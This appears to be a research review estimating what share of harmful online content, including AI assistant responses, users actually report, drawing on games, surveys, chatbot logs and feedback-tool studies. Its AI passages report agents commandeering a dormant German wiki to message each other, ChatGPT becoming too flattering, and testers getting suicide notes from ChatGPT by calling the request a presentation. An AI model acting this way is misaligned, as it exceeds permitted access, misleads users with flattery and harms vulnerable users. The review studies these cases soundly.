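To measure a reporting rate without relying on memory, a company needs a way to find harmful behaviour that does not depend on user reports. Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, has used Modulate's ToxMod software to monitor players' voice chat for abuse since August 2023. In Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024), the company wrote that "only 1 in 5 users reported" the disruptive behaviour the software had found.

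This is the closest thing to a measured rate of everyday reporting, because it covers ordinary players in real matches and includes incidents that nobody reported.

It is unclear, though, whether the one-in-five figure counts players or incidents. If one in five of the players who heard an incident reported it, the figure is a viewer reporting rate. If one in five incidents led to a report, it is a capture rate, at least for incidents the software can detect. Suppose five other players heard each incident and decided independently whether to report it. A viewer reporting rate of 20% would then give a capture rate of about 67%, whereas a capture rate of 20% would mean each listener had about a 4% chance of reporting.

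The lower of these capture rates fits better with the slides *Challenges inhibiting platforms from effective moderation*, in which Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, writes that ToxMod typically finds ten times more than player reports do. If each report concerned a separate incident, players would have reported at most about one in ten of the incidents the software found. But this is a general claim from the company that sells the software, and Call of Duty may differ from Modulate's other customers.

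A reporting rate depends on what counts as one incident. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) analysed 15.6 million Call of Duty matches and classed a player as toxic in a match if ToxMod flagged at least one thing they said. By that method, a player who shouts ten slurs in a match counts once. If listeners report only some of the slurs, the reporting rate will be higher per player than per slur.

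Incidents that the software misses create a further problem. Let d be the share of all harmful incidents that the software detects, r₁ the share of detected incidents that someone reports, and r₂ the share of missed incidents that someone reports. Then

capture rate = d × r₁ + (1 − d) × r₂

If Activision's figure refers to incidents, r₁ is 20%, but the company did not publish d or r₂. Suppose the software detects 60% of incidents. If the ones it misses are subtle and players report only 5% of them, the overall capture rate is 14%. If the missed incidents are blatant and players report 30%, it is 24%. Either is possible, because software may miss veiled insults that players also let pass, but it could also miss slurs that are obvious to players who speak a language it doesn't cover, such as French. At the time of Activision's post, the software covered only English, Spanish and Portuguese.

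Software can also flag harmless speech. If 10% of the detected incidents were mistakes and nobody reported those, players would have reported 22% of the genuine ones instead of 20%. Pappas says moderators can act on more than 98% of ToxMod's own reports, which would make this correction very small.

The overlap between what software finds and what users report is also the starting point for capture-recapture, which section 6 explains.

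### What players leave unreported

A detector can also show how unreported abuse differs from reported abuse. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) used ToxBuster, a detector for written chat, and found that many of the players it flagged had no reports against them. Players with more than three chat reports against them averaged five flagged lines per match. Only about 6% of the toxic players without a chat report would meet that average.

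Most unreported players therefore wrote fewer abusive lines than the players who received several reports. This somewhat supports the possibility, raised in section 2, that unreported abuse is milder. But the number of lines doesn't measure severity, since a single line can contain a serious threat. Players who write more abuse also give others more chances to report them.

Data that includes only reported cases cannot show how much abuse goes unreported. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) examined League of Legends, where abuse reaches either four teammates or all nine other players. On average, no more than two players per match reported it. The researchers rightly call this low, but even two out of nine overstates the usual rate, because the data included only matches with at least one report.

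Leaving out matches with no reports can make reporting look much more common than it is. If nine players each had a 1% chance of reporting abuse, about 91% of abusive matches would produce no report. The remaining matches would average 1.04 reports each, so it would look as though 12% of players reported abuse.

Players on the opposing team reported more often when someone in the chat asked for reports. This resembles the effect of Ofcom's prompt, but the researchers did not assign the requests at random, and people may ask for reports mainly when the abuse is bad.

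### How many reports are valid

On real platforms, most reports seem to lead to no action. Pappas cites figures from Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, and from the chat platform Discord. Riot could act on 13 million of 120 million player reports, or 10.8%, and Discord on about 15% of harassment reports. Pappas uses the figures to argue for automated detection, which Modulate sells, but Bejar's experience was similar at Facebook, where well over 90% of the issues people reported before 2015 did not break the company's rules.

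Nearly all the flags in the mock comment feed were on abuse, but harmful items are much rarer on most real platforms.

However, the share of reports a company can act on differs somewhat from the precision of reports, because moderators may lack the evidence to confirm a genuine incident or may find it too minor to punish. Surveys of users show somewhat higher success rates. In June 2025, 19% of UK adults who had reported or complained about their latest potential harm told Ofcom that the content had been removed. Among children who had reported harmful content, the figure was 27% in late 2025. These figures could rise with time, since 52% of the adults said nothing had happened yet.

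Low precision and a low capture rate pull an estimate in opposite directions. If each report concerns a different item,

total harmful items = reports × precision ÷ capture rate

Reports can outnumber harmful incidents even when most incidents go unreported. If 10.8% of 1,000 reports were valid, as at Riot, and those valid reports captured 20% of harmful incidents, as in Call of Duty, there would be 108 valid reports and 540 harmful incidents. The two rates come from different games, so 540 is not an estimate for either.

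### Removals that began with a report

Some platforms publish the share of their removals that began with a user report. This share mainly reflects how users and software split the work of finding harmful posts, though it can be mistaken for a capture rate.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 harmful posts. Software removes 4,000 before anyone sees them. Users see the other 6,000 and report 1,000, which the platform then removes. User reports led to 20% of the 5,000 removals, but users reported only 10% of all the harmful posts and 17% of those they saw. The published figure excludes the 5,000 posts that stay up.

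Now suppose better software removes 8,000 of the posts before anyone sees them. If users still report one in six of the posts they see, they will report about 333. The share of removals that began with a report falls from 20% to 4%, even though users are just as willing to report as before.

A policy change can move the figure in the other direction. Quint and colleagues describe Meta's decision in January 2025 to rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations. That decision would raise the share of removals that began with a report even if nobody reported more often.

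### Comparing the rates

| Setting | Year | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK social media users | Published 2024 | People who have ever reported | About 52% |
| UK adult internet users | 2018 | People who have ever reported | 21% |
| UK adults who had experienced online harm | 2018 | People who have ever reported (estimate) | About 47% |
| German general population | Published 2024 | People who have ever reported to a platform | 34% |
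| Politically active Germans | Published 2025 | People who have ever reported to a platform | Just over half |
| UK children aged 9–17 who had experienced harm | 2025 | People who have ever reported it | 36% |
| UK users | 2023 | People who reported the last harmful item | About 20% |
| UK adults | June 2025 | People who reported or flagged the last harmful item | 35% |
| UK adults | June 2025 | The same, with a narrower meaning of "report" (estimate) | About 23% |
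| UK people aged 13–24 | 2022 | People who reported harmful content they met | About 17% |
| UK children aged 11–17 | Spring 2025 | People who reported harmful content they had seen | 11% |
| UK children aged 11–17 | Late 2025 | People who reported harmful content they had seen | 12% |
| UK children aged 8–17 | Late 2025 | People who wanted to report something and did (wording ambiguous) | 19% |
| Instagram | 2021 | People with a bad experience in a week who reported it | 1% |
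| Call of Duty voice chat | 2023–24 | Players, or possibly incidents, among abuse that software found | About 20% |
| League of Legends | Published 2015 | Players reporting, in matches with at least one report | At most 2 of 4 or 9 on average |
| Riot Games | Not given | Reports the company could act on | 10.8% |
| Discord, harassment | 2020 | Reports the company could act on | About 15% |
| Facebook | Before 2015 | Reported issues that broke the rules | Well under 10% |
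| Instagram | 2021 | People who reported and got the content removed | 2% |
| UK adults | June 2025 | People who reported and said the content was removed | 19% |
| UK children aged 11–17 | Late 2025 | People who reported and said the content was removed | 27% |

The gap between 36% and 12% for UK children comes largely from what each survey counted, since one covered everything a child had ever reported and the other covered recent harmful content. Call of Duty's one in five and Ofcom's two in ten also measure different things, even though the proportions match, because the first concerns abuse that software detected and the second concerns what people remember.

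Differences within a single survey are more likely to be real. In the Internet Matters survey, 38% of children who had come across hate speech had reported it, compared with 23% of those who had come across misinformation. Both were among the most common harms, so a lack of opportunity is unlikely to explain the gap. Ofcom's figures of 11% and 12% for 11- to 17-year-olds, which also come from a single survey, suggest that the new rules had little immediate effect on reporting. But each round included only about 850 to 900 children, so Ofcom could easily have missed a change of a couple of percentage points.

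The gap between Instagram's 1% and Ofcom's two in ten is harder to explain. Both are shares of people who said they had come across something bad or potentially harmful. If Instagram took its 1% from records of submitted reports, much of the gap could come from survey respondents overstating how often they report. If Instagram instead asked users whether they had reported, the gap would need another explanation, perhaps the experiences each survey covered or how hard Instagram's reporting tools were to use.

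## Why reporting an AI assistant differs from reporting a post

People who report a post often do so for other people's sake. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had flagged something in the previous month, most of them from marginalised groups. More than half thought every user had a duty to flag content that breaks a platform's norms, and some compared it to cleaning up a shared space. Others were thinking of their children or friends, or hoped a stranger would one day do the same for them. When participants wanted to protect themselves, they tended to block the account instead.

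Quint and colleagues found similar motives in their survey of people who had used the German reporting service REspect!. When asked why they reported content in general, 35% cited civic duty and 19% advocacy for a cause, while relatively few cited their own experience of hate speech. About 39% had reported content aimed at a group they didn't belong to, while 18% had reported an attack on themselves. The 35% may be too high because civic duty is a flattering answer, but the targets of the reports also suggest that many people were acting for others.

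People also flag posts to get them removed. Participants in the interviews became less willing to flag when a platform left flagged posts up, and some became more selective about what they flagged. One woman thought a post calling a sexual assault victim a liar should come down, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion.

Some people who report posts want the author to face consequences. Several interviewees flagged the account as well as the post when the content was extreme or its author kept posting similar things. They saw flagging the account as more serious because the author could lose it. Some REspect! users wanted prosecutions, and one wrote that Holocaust denial "must not go unpunished". But the survey's fixed list of motives did not include punishment, so its percentages don't measure how common this wish is.

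Some interviewees had also flagged posts because a friend in a group chat asked them to, and one said he might do so without checking the post. Others valued flagging as a way to be heard, whether or not it led to any action.

In both studies, the answers about motives come only from people who report. They help explain why those people report, but they don't show how much harmful content others see without reporting it.

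### Which motives survive in a private chat

Most of these motives are probably weaker when the harmful text is an assistant's response in a private conversation, though neither study asked about assistants.

Flagging a post may stop many other people from seeing it. A response in a private chat usually has no other readers, so reporting it protects others only if the provider uses the report to fix a fault that would also have affected them. The user can't tell whether this will happen. Removal also matters less, because the user has already read the response and can delete the chat themselves.

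A user who reports an AI response has no author to punish, because the only account in the conversation is their own. They might want to hold the company responsible, but posting a screenshot would do that more publicly than filling in a form, and it would also involve friends who could not otherwise see the response. Of the motives for reporting a post, the wish to be heard applies best to AI responses, since a user can still tell the company that its product got something wrong.

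A user who gets a bad response in a chat can also ask again, which isn't possible with a post in a feed. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes badly. Half described repeating or rephrasing the request, which one put down to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, switched to a different assistant or finished the job themselves. Each of these gets the user closer to what they wanted, whereas a report takes time and leaves them with the same bad response.

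Five of the 16 had little experience of using assistants for complex tasks, and they were especially likely to give up. Four of the five said they hadn't known they could give feedback, and three said that ChatGPT had never prompted them to. "Feedback" in this study mostly means telling the assistant what is wrong, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about reports to the provider. But people who don't know they can correct an assistant may not know they can report it either.

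From the interviews, Sharma and colleagues derived four barriers to good feedback:

- *Common ground*: the assistant loses track of the user's goal, and the user abandons the conversation instead of correcting it.
- *Verifiability*: the assistant makes unsupported claims, and the user doesn't check them.
- *Communication*: the assistant fails to ask what the user means, and the user struggles to explain what is wrong.
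- *Informativeness*: the assistant gives too much or too little, and the user replies with something as brief as "try again".

The interviewees mainly complained about poor quality, not harm, but two of the barriers seem likely to matter for harm reports too. People can't report a dangerous error in a response they never check, and someone who finds it hard to explain what is wrong may give up on a form that asks for details.

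The researchers then tested whether a better interface would help. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a version that let them attach comments to particular passages and could ask them to clarify vague complaints. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of feedback messages gave the assistant something specific to act on, compared with 66% with ordinary ChatGPT, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. The share of clear messages rose only from 78% to 85%, which could easily be chance. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them.

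This is good evidence that an interface can get more detail from people who are already giving feedback. It doesn't show that more people would report harm, because participants had to give feedback to complete the tasks, and the tasks involved funding applications and neighbourhood plans.

### Six kinds of harmful response

Whether a user reports a harmful response also depends on their relationship to it. A user of an assistant may have asked for the response and may benefit from it, unlike the typical reader of an abusive comment in a feed. The table divides harmful responses by this relationship. The last kind involves an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as editing files or using websites.

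| User's position | Example | Chance of a report (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want the response and finds it offensive | A slur in a bedtime story | Highest of the six |
| Has not noticed the harm | A wrong dose of a medicine | Almost none, unless the user finds out later |
| Welcomes the response | Praise for a delusional plan | Low |
| Asked for the harmful content | A convincing scam email | Very low |
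| Is not the person harmed | A false accusation against a neighbour | Low |
| Did not see what an agent did | Spam posted on a stranger's website | Low, unless the results come to light |

The ratings in the last column are inferred from each group's likely reasons to report or not to report. The studies of feedback tools did not measure a reporting rate for any of these groups.

Unwanted, offensive responses are the harmful responses most like abuse in a feed, because the user sees them, objects to them and has no reason to hide them. If the flagging rate of about one half from the mock comment feed applies to any harmful responses, it applies to these. Users probably flag them less often than that in everyday use, because participants in those experiments had instructions to flag and could not replace an abusive comment by asking for another.

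A user who thinks a wrong answer is right has no reason to report it. One of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed relied on "more of a gut check" than a line-by-line reading, and another copied and pasted responses when short of time. In the 20-person test, the researchers judged that about half of the assistant's turns contained unverifiable information, whichever interface people used. Such information is often harmless, so this figure doesn't measure dangerous errors, but it suggests that users have many chances to miss one. Some will discover the error later, perhaps after taking the wrong dose. By then they may have lost track of the conversation or have more urgent things to do than report it.

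Flattery and agreement can even produce feedback that makes the harm worse. Frik and colleagues point out that, according to OpenAI, a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering after a 2025 update to GPT-4o. However, four of the 16 interviewees in the study by Sharma and colleagues were uncomfortable that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear. These users might report flattery if they thought of it as a harm and not just an annoying habit.

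Someone who asks for a scam email and gets a good one has no complaint, and a report would show the provider what they asked for. A person in crisis who asks about methods of suicide may see the answer as help. In either case, the user is unlikely to tell the provider that the assistant should have refused. The main exception is probably researchers who request harmful content to test the safeguards.

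People can report a post that harms someone else because they can see it in a feed. Many REspect! users, for example, reported abuse of groups they didn't belong to. In a private chat, only the user sees the response. If they asked for a message to harass an ex-partner, they are the harasser. If the assistant makes an unprompted false accusation about a stranger, the user may not know that it is false. The victim may eventually see the text on social media and report it to that platform, but the assistant's provider may never hear of it.

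Agents make harm even harder to notice. A user may see only a short summary of an hour's work, and the thumbs buttons sit under messages, not under each action the agent took. Sometimes the damage is obvious, as when one interviewee complained that an assistant kept "messing up other parts of my code". But the harm may also happen on someone else's property. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to each other. OpenAI, not a user, filed the incident report with the European Commission.

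Users can change their minds about a response. Someone may enjoy an assistant's praise in March and regret acting on it in June. A provider will miss these changes if it counts reports only soon after each conversation, or if its reporting form makes old conversations hard to find.

The mixture of positions has a large effect on the capture rate, which is the average of the reporting rates for each kind of response, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 10% of harmful responses are unwanted and offensive, and users report half of those but only 1% of the rest. Then

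capture rate = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 5.9%

With these invented figures, 1,000 valid reports would imply about 17,000 harmful responses, not 2,000. Offensive responses would make up about 85% of the reports but only 10% of the harmful responses, so a provider that set its priorities by counting reports would neglect most of the harm.

### Finding the right place to report

Users who want to report a response first have to find out how. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, lawyers and engineers, to rate feedback tools from 12 products, with each person assessing three. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than giving other feedback, and often involved far too much text.

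Once people had opened a form, they did not always find categories for harm or bias among the top-level options, even when the product offered them. Some products put a "Report" option somewhere else. The wording could also mislead people. In the researchers' tests with 13 eBay users, participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous and didn't think of harassment or bullying. They also doubted that they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law.

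When Frik and colleagues put a separate flag beside the thumbs, as on a social platform, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. The researchers instead recommend keeping the thumbs for every kind of problem and adding a "Report a problem" option in a menu for people who think their complaint is too serious for a thumbs-down. This seems sensible because some participants who saw a potentially harmful response had skipped the thumbs, but a small prototype test can't show how many more reports the option would bring in. In Ofcom's trials, very few people used a reporting option behind a menu, which is another reason not to rely on the menu alone.

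Even specialists have trouble finding the right channel. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and public incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to, who look for such flaws in their work, did not know about the existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

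The 12 reporting systems differed in what counted as a reportable problem. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, others only incidents that had already caused harm. Only three allowed anonymous reports. A person who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each, because companies showed little sign of sharing reports with competitors. In some cases, such as sexual images of children, sending the evidence could be a crime, yet few of the systems included instructions for this.

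The researchers built FLARE-AI to deal with these problems. It uses a few questions to classify the flaw, requires only six fields, and can send one report to several developers and databases. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports. It is mainly for people who set out to find flaws, and an ordinary user who gets one bad answer is more likely to look for a report button in the app.

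### What happens to a reported chat

Unlike flagging someone else's public post, reporting a chat with an AI assistant draws attention to the user's own words. A conversation that ends in bad medical advice may begin with the user describing their symptoms. In this respect, private messaging is a closer comparison than a public feed. Zhang and colleagues cite research on encrypted messaging apps in which people weighed the risk to their privacy when deciding whether to report harassment and how much of the conversation to include.

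Users of AI assistants often can't choose how much of a conversation to include in a report. OpenAI lets people opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but any feedback they then give covers the entire conversation. A notice on the form warns that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models. Since a harm report in ChatGPT starts with the thumbs-down button, a user who wants to report one response may have to share everything that came before it.

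When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other chats. It may use the feedback for research and model training. Removing the ID won't make a conversation anonymous if the user has typed their name or described an unusual illness.

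The provider already has the conversation on its servers, so a report reveals less than it might seem to. Reporting changes how long the provider may keep the text, what the provider may use it for and how likely an employee is to read it.

It isn't clear how much these rules discourage people from reporting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a ChatGPT user, o.auth, worried that the buttons' presence meant the company was training on their chats. Most of the 13 eBay users, however, were not very concerned about sending feedback under their own ID, and some preferred it because the company could then follow up. Many also expected a thumbs-down to include the interaction that led to the problem. But they were imagining problems with a shopping tool, and people may feel differently about a conversation on their mental health.

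Some users may also worry that reporting a response could put their account at risk. OpenAI can take enforcement action over a user's content or activity, although the user can appeal. Its policy doesn't single out people who report responses, but someone who coaxed an assistant into breaking its rules and then reported the response would be sending the company evidence of how they did it. Frik and colleagues note that most products don't explain the possible consequences of giving feedback, and that people may hold back if they expect something as harsh as police involvement.

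These fears have some basis when the content is illegal. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US service for reporting child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The figure doesn't show how OpenAI found the material, so it isn't evidence that users get into trouble for reporting a response. The risk of reporting most harmful responses is probably tiny, and the main deterrent may be that users don't know this.

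### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed often lost interest in flagging when platforms ignored them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested whether reports about ChatGPT might be ignored too. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* (2025) describes how researchers created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they used it to hold two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes said the request was for a presentation.

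ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and gave instructions for sticking to a very low-calorie diet. The next day, the researchers picked the 20 most harmful responses and reported each one separately through OpenAI's web form, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports. The reply didn't identify which report it concerned, address the harmful content or offer a next step.

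*ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the findings on 30 October. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to them publicly.

The test measured whether OpenAI replied, so it can't show whether the company read the reports or acted on them. All 20 reports came from one account and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have handled them together, and may even have meant its single reply to cover them all. CCDH also used its own definition of harmful content, and OpenAI might have judged some of the responses acceptable. A real 13-year-old who sent these reports about suicide wouldn't know any of this, only that most of them got no reply.

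The result is weak evidence about how many users report in the first place. Most people who use the form will not have used it before, so a missing reply can't have discouraged them. It could discourage them from reporting again. In the German survey, a small group of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports. If the same is true for AI assistants, a provider that doesn't reply could lose many reports by discouraging a few people.

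OpenAI's handling of reports may have changed since the test. Its page about EU rules now states that it reviews reports of illegal content, may remove or restrict that content, and aims to answer users' queries in a timely way. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline for compliance. The added duties include independent audits and public reporting, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is less certain how far they cover conversations like those in the test, which did not depend on a web search.

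### Why users might report assistants more often

There are also good reasons to expect users of assistants to report more than people scrolling through a feed. One is that people scroll past most posts but usually read at least some of a response they asked for. In the model from section 1, γ, the chance that a user fails to examine an item, should therefore be much lower for assistants. If β, the chance of reporting a harmful item after examining it, were the same in both settings, a user would be more likely to report a harmful response than a harmful post.

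The button is also easier to find. On a computer or phone, ChatGPT's thumbs-down icon is right under the response, while Instagram and YouTube put their reporting option behind a menu. All 13 eBay users noticed the thumbs icons when they were below the AI's output. In Ofcom's trial, moving the reporting option out of a menu tripled the share of people who used it. The comparison isn't exact, because the thumbs-down in ChatGPT only begins a report.

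Some of the social reasons not to report a post also don't apply to an assistant. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed received abusive private messages after speaking out against a post and flagging it. An assistant won't retaliate, and reporting it won't take away another person's account or silence anyone's opinion. The user also can't assume somebody else will deal with the problem, since nobody else has seen it.

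Users may want to improve a product they rely on. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day has more to gain from a repair than someone who sees one abusive comment from a stranger. Some eBay participants immediately saw the value of feedback for training AI models and fixing faults, although others doubted anyone would read it. Frik and colleagues found that products rarely explained how feedback would benefit users, and that phrases such as "help improve the model" emphasised what the company would gain. Participants were more confident that the company would use their feedback when the form offered AI-specific categories.

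A provider could also ask users to report harmful responses. A prompt greatly increased reporting in Ofcom's trial, and some of the inexperienced users interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said they stayed silent partly because no one had asked them. When a user complains, for example by saying "that's a horrible thing to say", the assistant could offer to report the response. This might work well for offensive content, where the user has already objected. It would help less with errors the user hasn't noticed, and a person who welcomed or requested the harmful response would have little reason to accept the offer.

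These advantages could therefore raise the reporting rate substantially for some responses without raising the overall capture rate much. In the earlier example, one harmful response in ten was unwanted and offensive. If a better button and a well-timed prompt led users to report 80% of those responses instead of 50%, the overall capture rate would rise from 5.9% to 8.9%, still leaving more than nine in ten harmful responses unreported.

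## What records and surveys of AI assistant use show

No public study appears to measure the share of harmful AI responses that users report, so the existing evidence is indirect. To measure it, researchers would need a sample of an assistant's responses, a judgement of which ones were harmful and a record of which ones users reported. Providers could assemble all this from their own logs.

Ofcom surveys people about what they did after the last harmful thing they saw online, but nobody seems to have run an equivalent survey about AI responses. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 10% of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. That figure doesn't show how many of them reported the response.

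Frik and colleagues describe user research on feedback tools for generative AI as scarce, with one notable exception. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 84% had given feedback, but the researchers had set out to recruit such people, so the figure is not an estimate for users in general. They asked the 152 people who had sent written comments why they had done so. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product or report a bug. Social or ethical concern about a response was the least common of the listed motives, even though OpenAI had asked for examples of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT and had run a competition for them, with $500 in credits for each winner. But these users may have seen few harmful responses.

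Transparency reports don't show how many harmful responses go unreported either. EU law requires providers such as OpenAI to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including how they handle user notices, but a count of notices leaves out every harmful response that nobody reported. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports. As with social platforms, counts from each source would show how many cases came from each, but not what share of all harmful responses were caught.

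In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked providers to publish how often each kind of harmful output occurs. They pointed out that this would only require analysing a small sample of conversations.

### A rough rate from Meta's chatbot

The closest data to a capture rate come from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.8 million of its messages. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could pick a reason, including "inappropriate". The researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with three people voting on each.

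Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the reporting rate, which they did not calculate themselves. The crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 messages in the full dataset. Users flagged 0.10% of all the bot's messages as inappropriate, or about 2,800. When crowdworkers reviewed the flagged messages, they rated 46% as good. That leaves about 1,500 valid flags, or 5% of the inappropriate messages. The true rate may be slightly lower, because some of these 1,500 messages may have been bad for another reason, such as making no sense.

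| Conversations | Judged inappropriate by crowdworkers | Flagged as inappropriate by users | Flagged messages that crowdworkers rated good | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1% | 0.10% | 46% | 5% |
| Standard | 0.59% | 0.10% | 44% | 9% |
| Adversarial | 2.4% | 0.10% | 50% | 2% |

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if safety software had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In many of these conversations, the user was sending abuse or trying to provoke the bot. The bot's messages were inappropriate four times as often as in standard conversations, yet users flagged them no more often. This fits the expectation in section 4 that people rarely report harmful content they asked for.

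Users were not especially likely to report inappropriate messages, either. The same method gives a thumbs-down rate of about 7% for messages that crowdworkers considered bad for any reason.

These estimates are rough. The 1.1% figure comes from crowdworkers' ratings of only about 6,000 of the bot's messages, roughly 70 of which were inappropriate, so the true capture rate could easily be a point or two higher or lower. Meta also ran a filter that replaced replies it judged unsafe with a stock response, so users saw only the inappropriate messages that got past it. BlenderBot 3 mostly made conversation, and users may not flag a chatbot's crude remark at the same rate as dangerous medical advice from a current assistant.

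Still, these were real users, and nobody had told them to look for messages to flag. Their estimated capture rate of 5% is about a tenth of the flagging rate in the mock comment feed.

### How often users give any feedback

Records from more recent assistants show that people rarely rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. They chose 372 developers at random from those who had made more than ten requests. These developers rated about 200 of their 36,000 turns (0.6%), where a turn is one request and the assistant's answer. The ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%).

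The developers often showed what they thought in their next message instead. One wrote, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" The researchers used an AI model to classify the sentiment of each message, and it classified about 7% of turns as negative and about 1% as positive.

The model probably missed many messages that expressed a feeling. The researchers checked 50 messages in each category by hand and agreed with 85% of the model's negative labels but only 75% of its neutral ones. If a quarter of all the messages labeled neutral did express a feeling, the model missed more than twice as many such messages as it found. A sample of 50 is too small to be sure of the number.

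Studies differ widely on how often users give feedback in ChatGPT conversations. They draw on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction, such as "thank you", and dissatisfaction, such as "revise it", and found feedback in about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite the same project for a much lower figure, 3.89% of about a million conversations.

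Much of the difference comes from the denominator. Shi and colleagues counted only conversations with more than one turn, because a user who sends a single message has no chance to comment on the answer. The numerators can't come from the same count either, because the lower percentage is based on 38,992 conversations with feedback, while Shi and colleagues list at most about 19,000.

A broader definition of feedback gives a far higher rate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 conversations.

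| Setting | What counts as feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Google coding assistant | Positive or negative sentiment in the next message | About 8% of turns |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | About 4.5% of bot messages, 19% of conversations |
| WildChat, as cited by Sharma and colleagues | Comments in the chat | 3.89% of conversations |
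| WildChat, as counted by Shi and colleagues | Comments in the chat | About 12.8% of multi-turn conversations |
| WildChat, labelled by Liu and colleagues | Comments, rephrased requests and requests for more detail | 30 of 34 second messages |

Users' estimates of how often they give feedback are higher than the rates in the logs. Of the 400 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they used them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey respondents were keen early users, while Google's developers were busy at work, so the two groups may really have behaved differently. But some of the gap probably comes from people overstating how often they give feedback, as they may also do in surveys about social media.

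### From all responses to harmful ones

None of the rates in the table is a reporting rate for harm. Their denominators include all responses or conversations, and most of those are harmless. Let q be the prevalence of harmful responses, h the share of harmful responses that users rate and s the share of harmless responses that they rate. Then

overall rating rate = q × h + (1 − q) × s

When q is small, h has almost no effect on the total. Suppose an assistant gives a million responses, 1,000 of them harmful, and users rate 6,000 responses in all, which is Google's 0.6%.

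| Harmful responses rated | Ratings of harmful responses | Ratings of harmless responses | Harmless responses rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 0.60% |
| Half | 500 | 5,500 | 0.55% |
| All | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% |

The overall rate is the same in all three rows, so a low rating rate can occur whether users rate every harmful response or none of them.

The overall rate becomes more informative only if harm is common. If 2% of the million responses were harmful, 6,000 ratings could cover at most 30% of those 20,000 responses.

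Ratings and comments in the chat aren't necessarily reports of harm. Shi and colleagues sorted dissatisfaction into nine categories, including factual errors, style and insufficient detail, but none was specifically for harm.

Some feedback on harmful responses is even positive. Liu and colleagues used software to score how toxic users' requests were, and found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing, and some did so as part of an attempt to get around its safeguards. This is direct evidence that some people who ask for harmful content are pleased to get it, though it doesn't show how many.

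### How users rated potentially harmful Claude conversations

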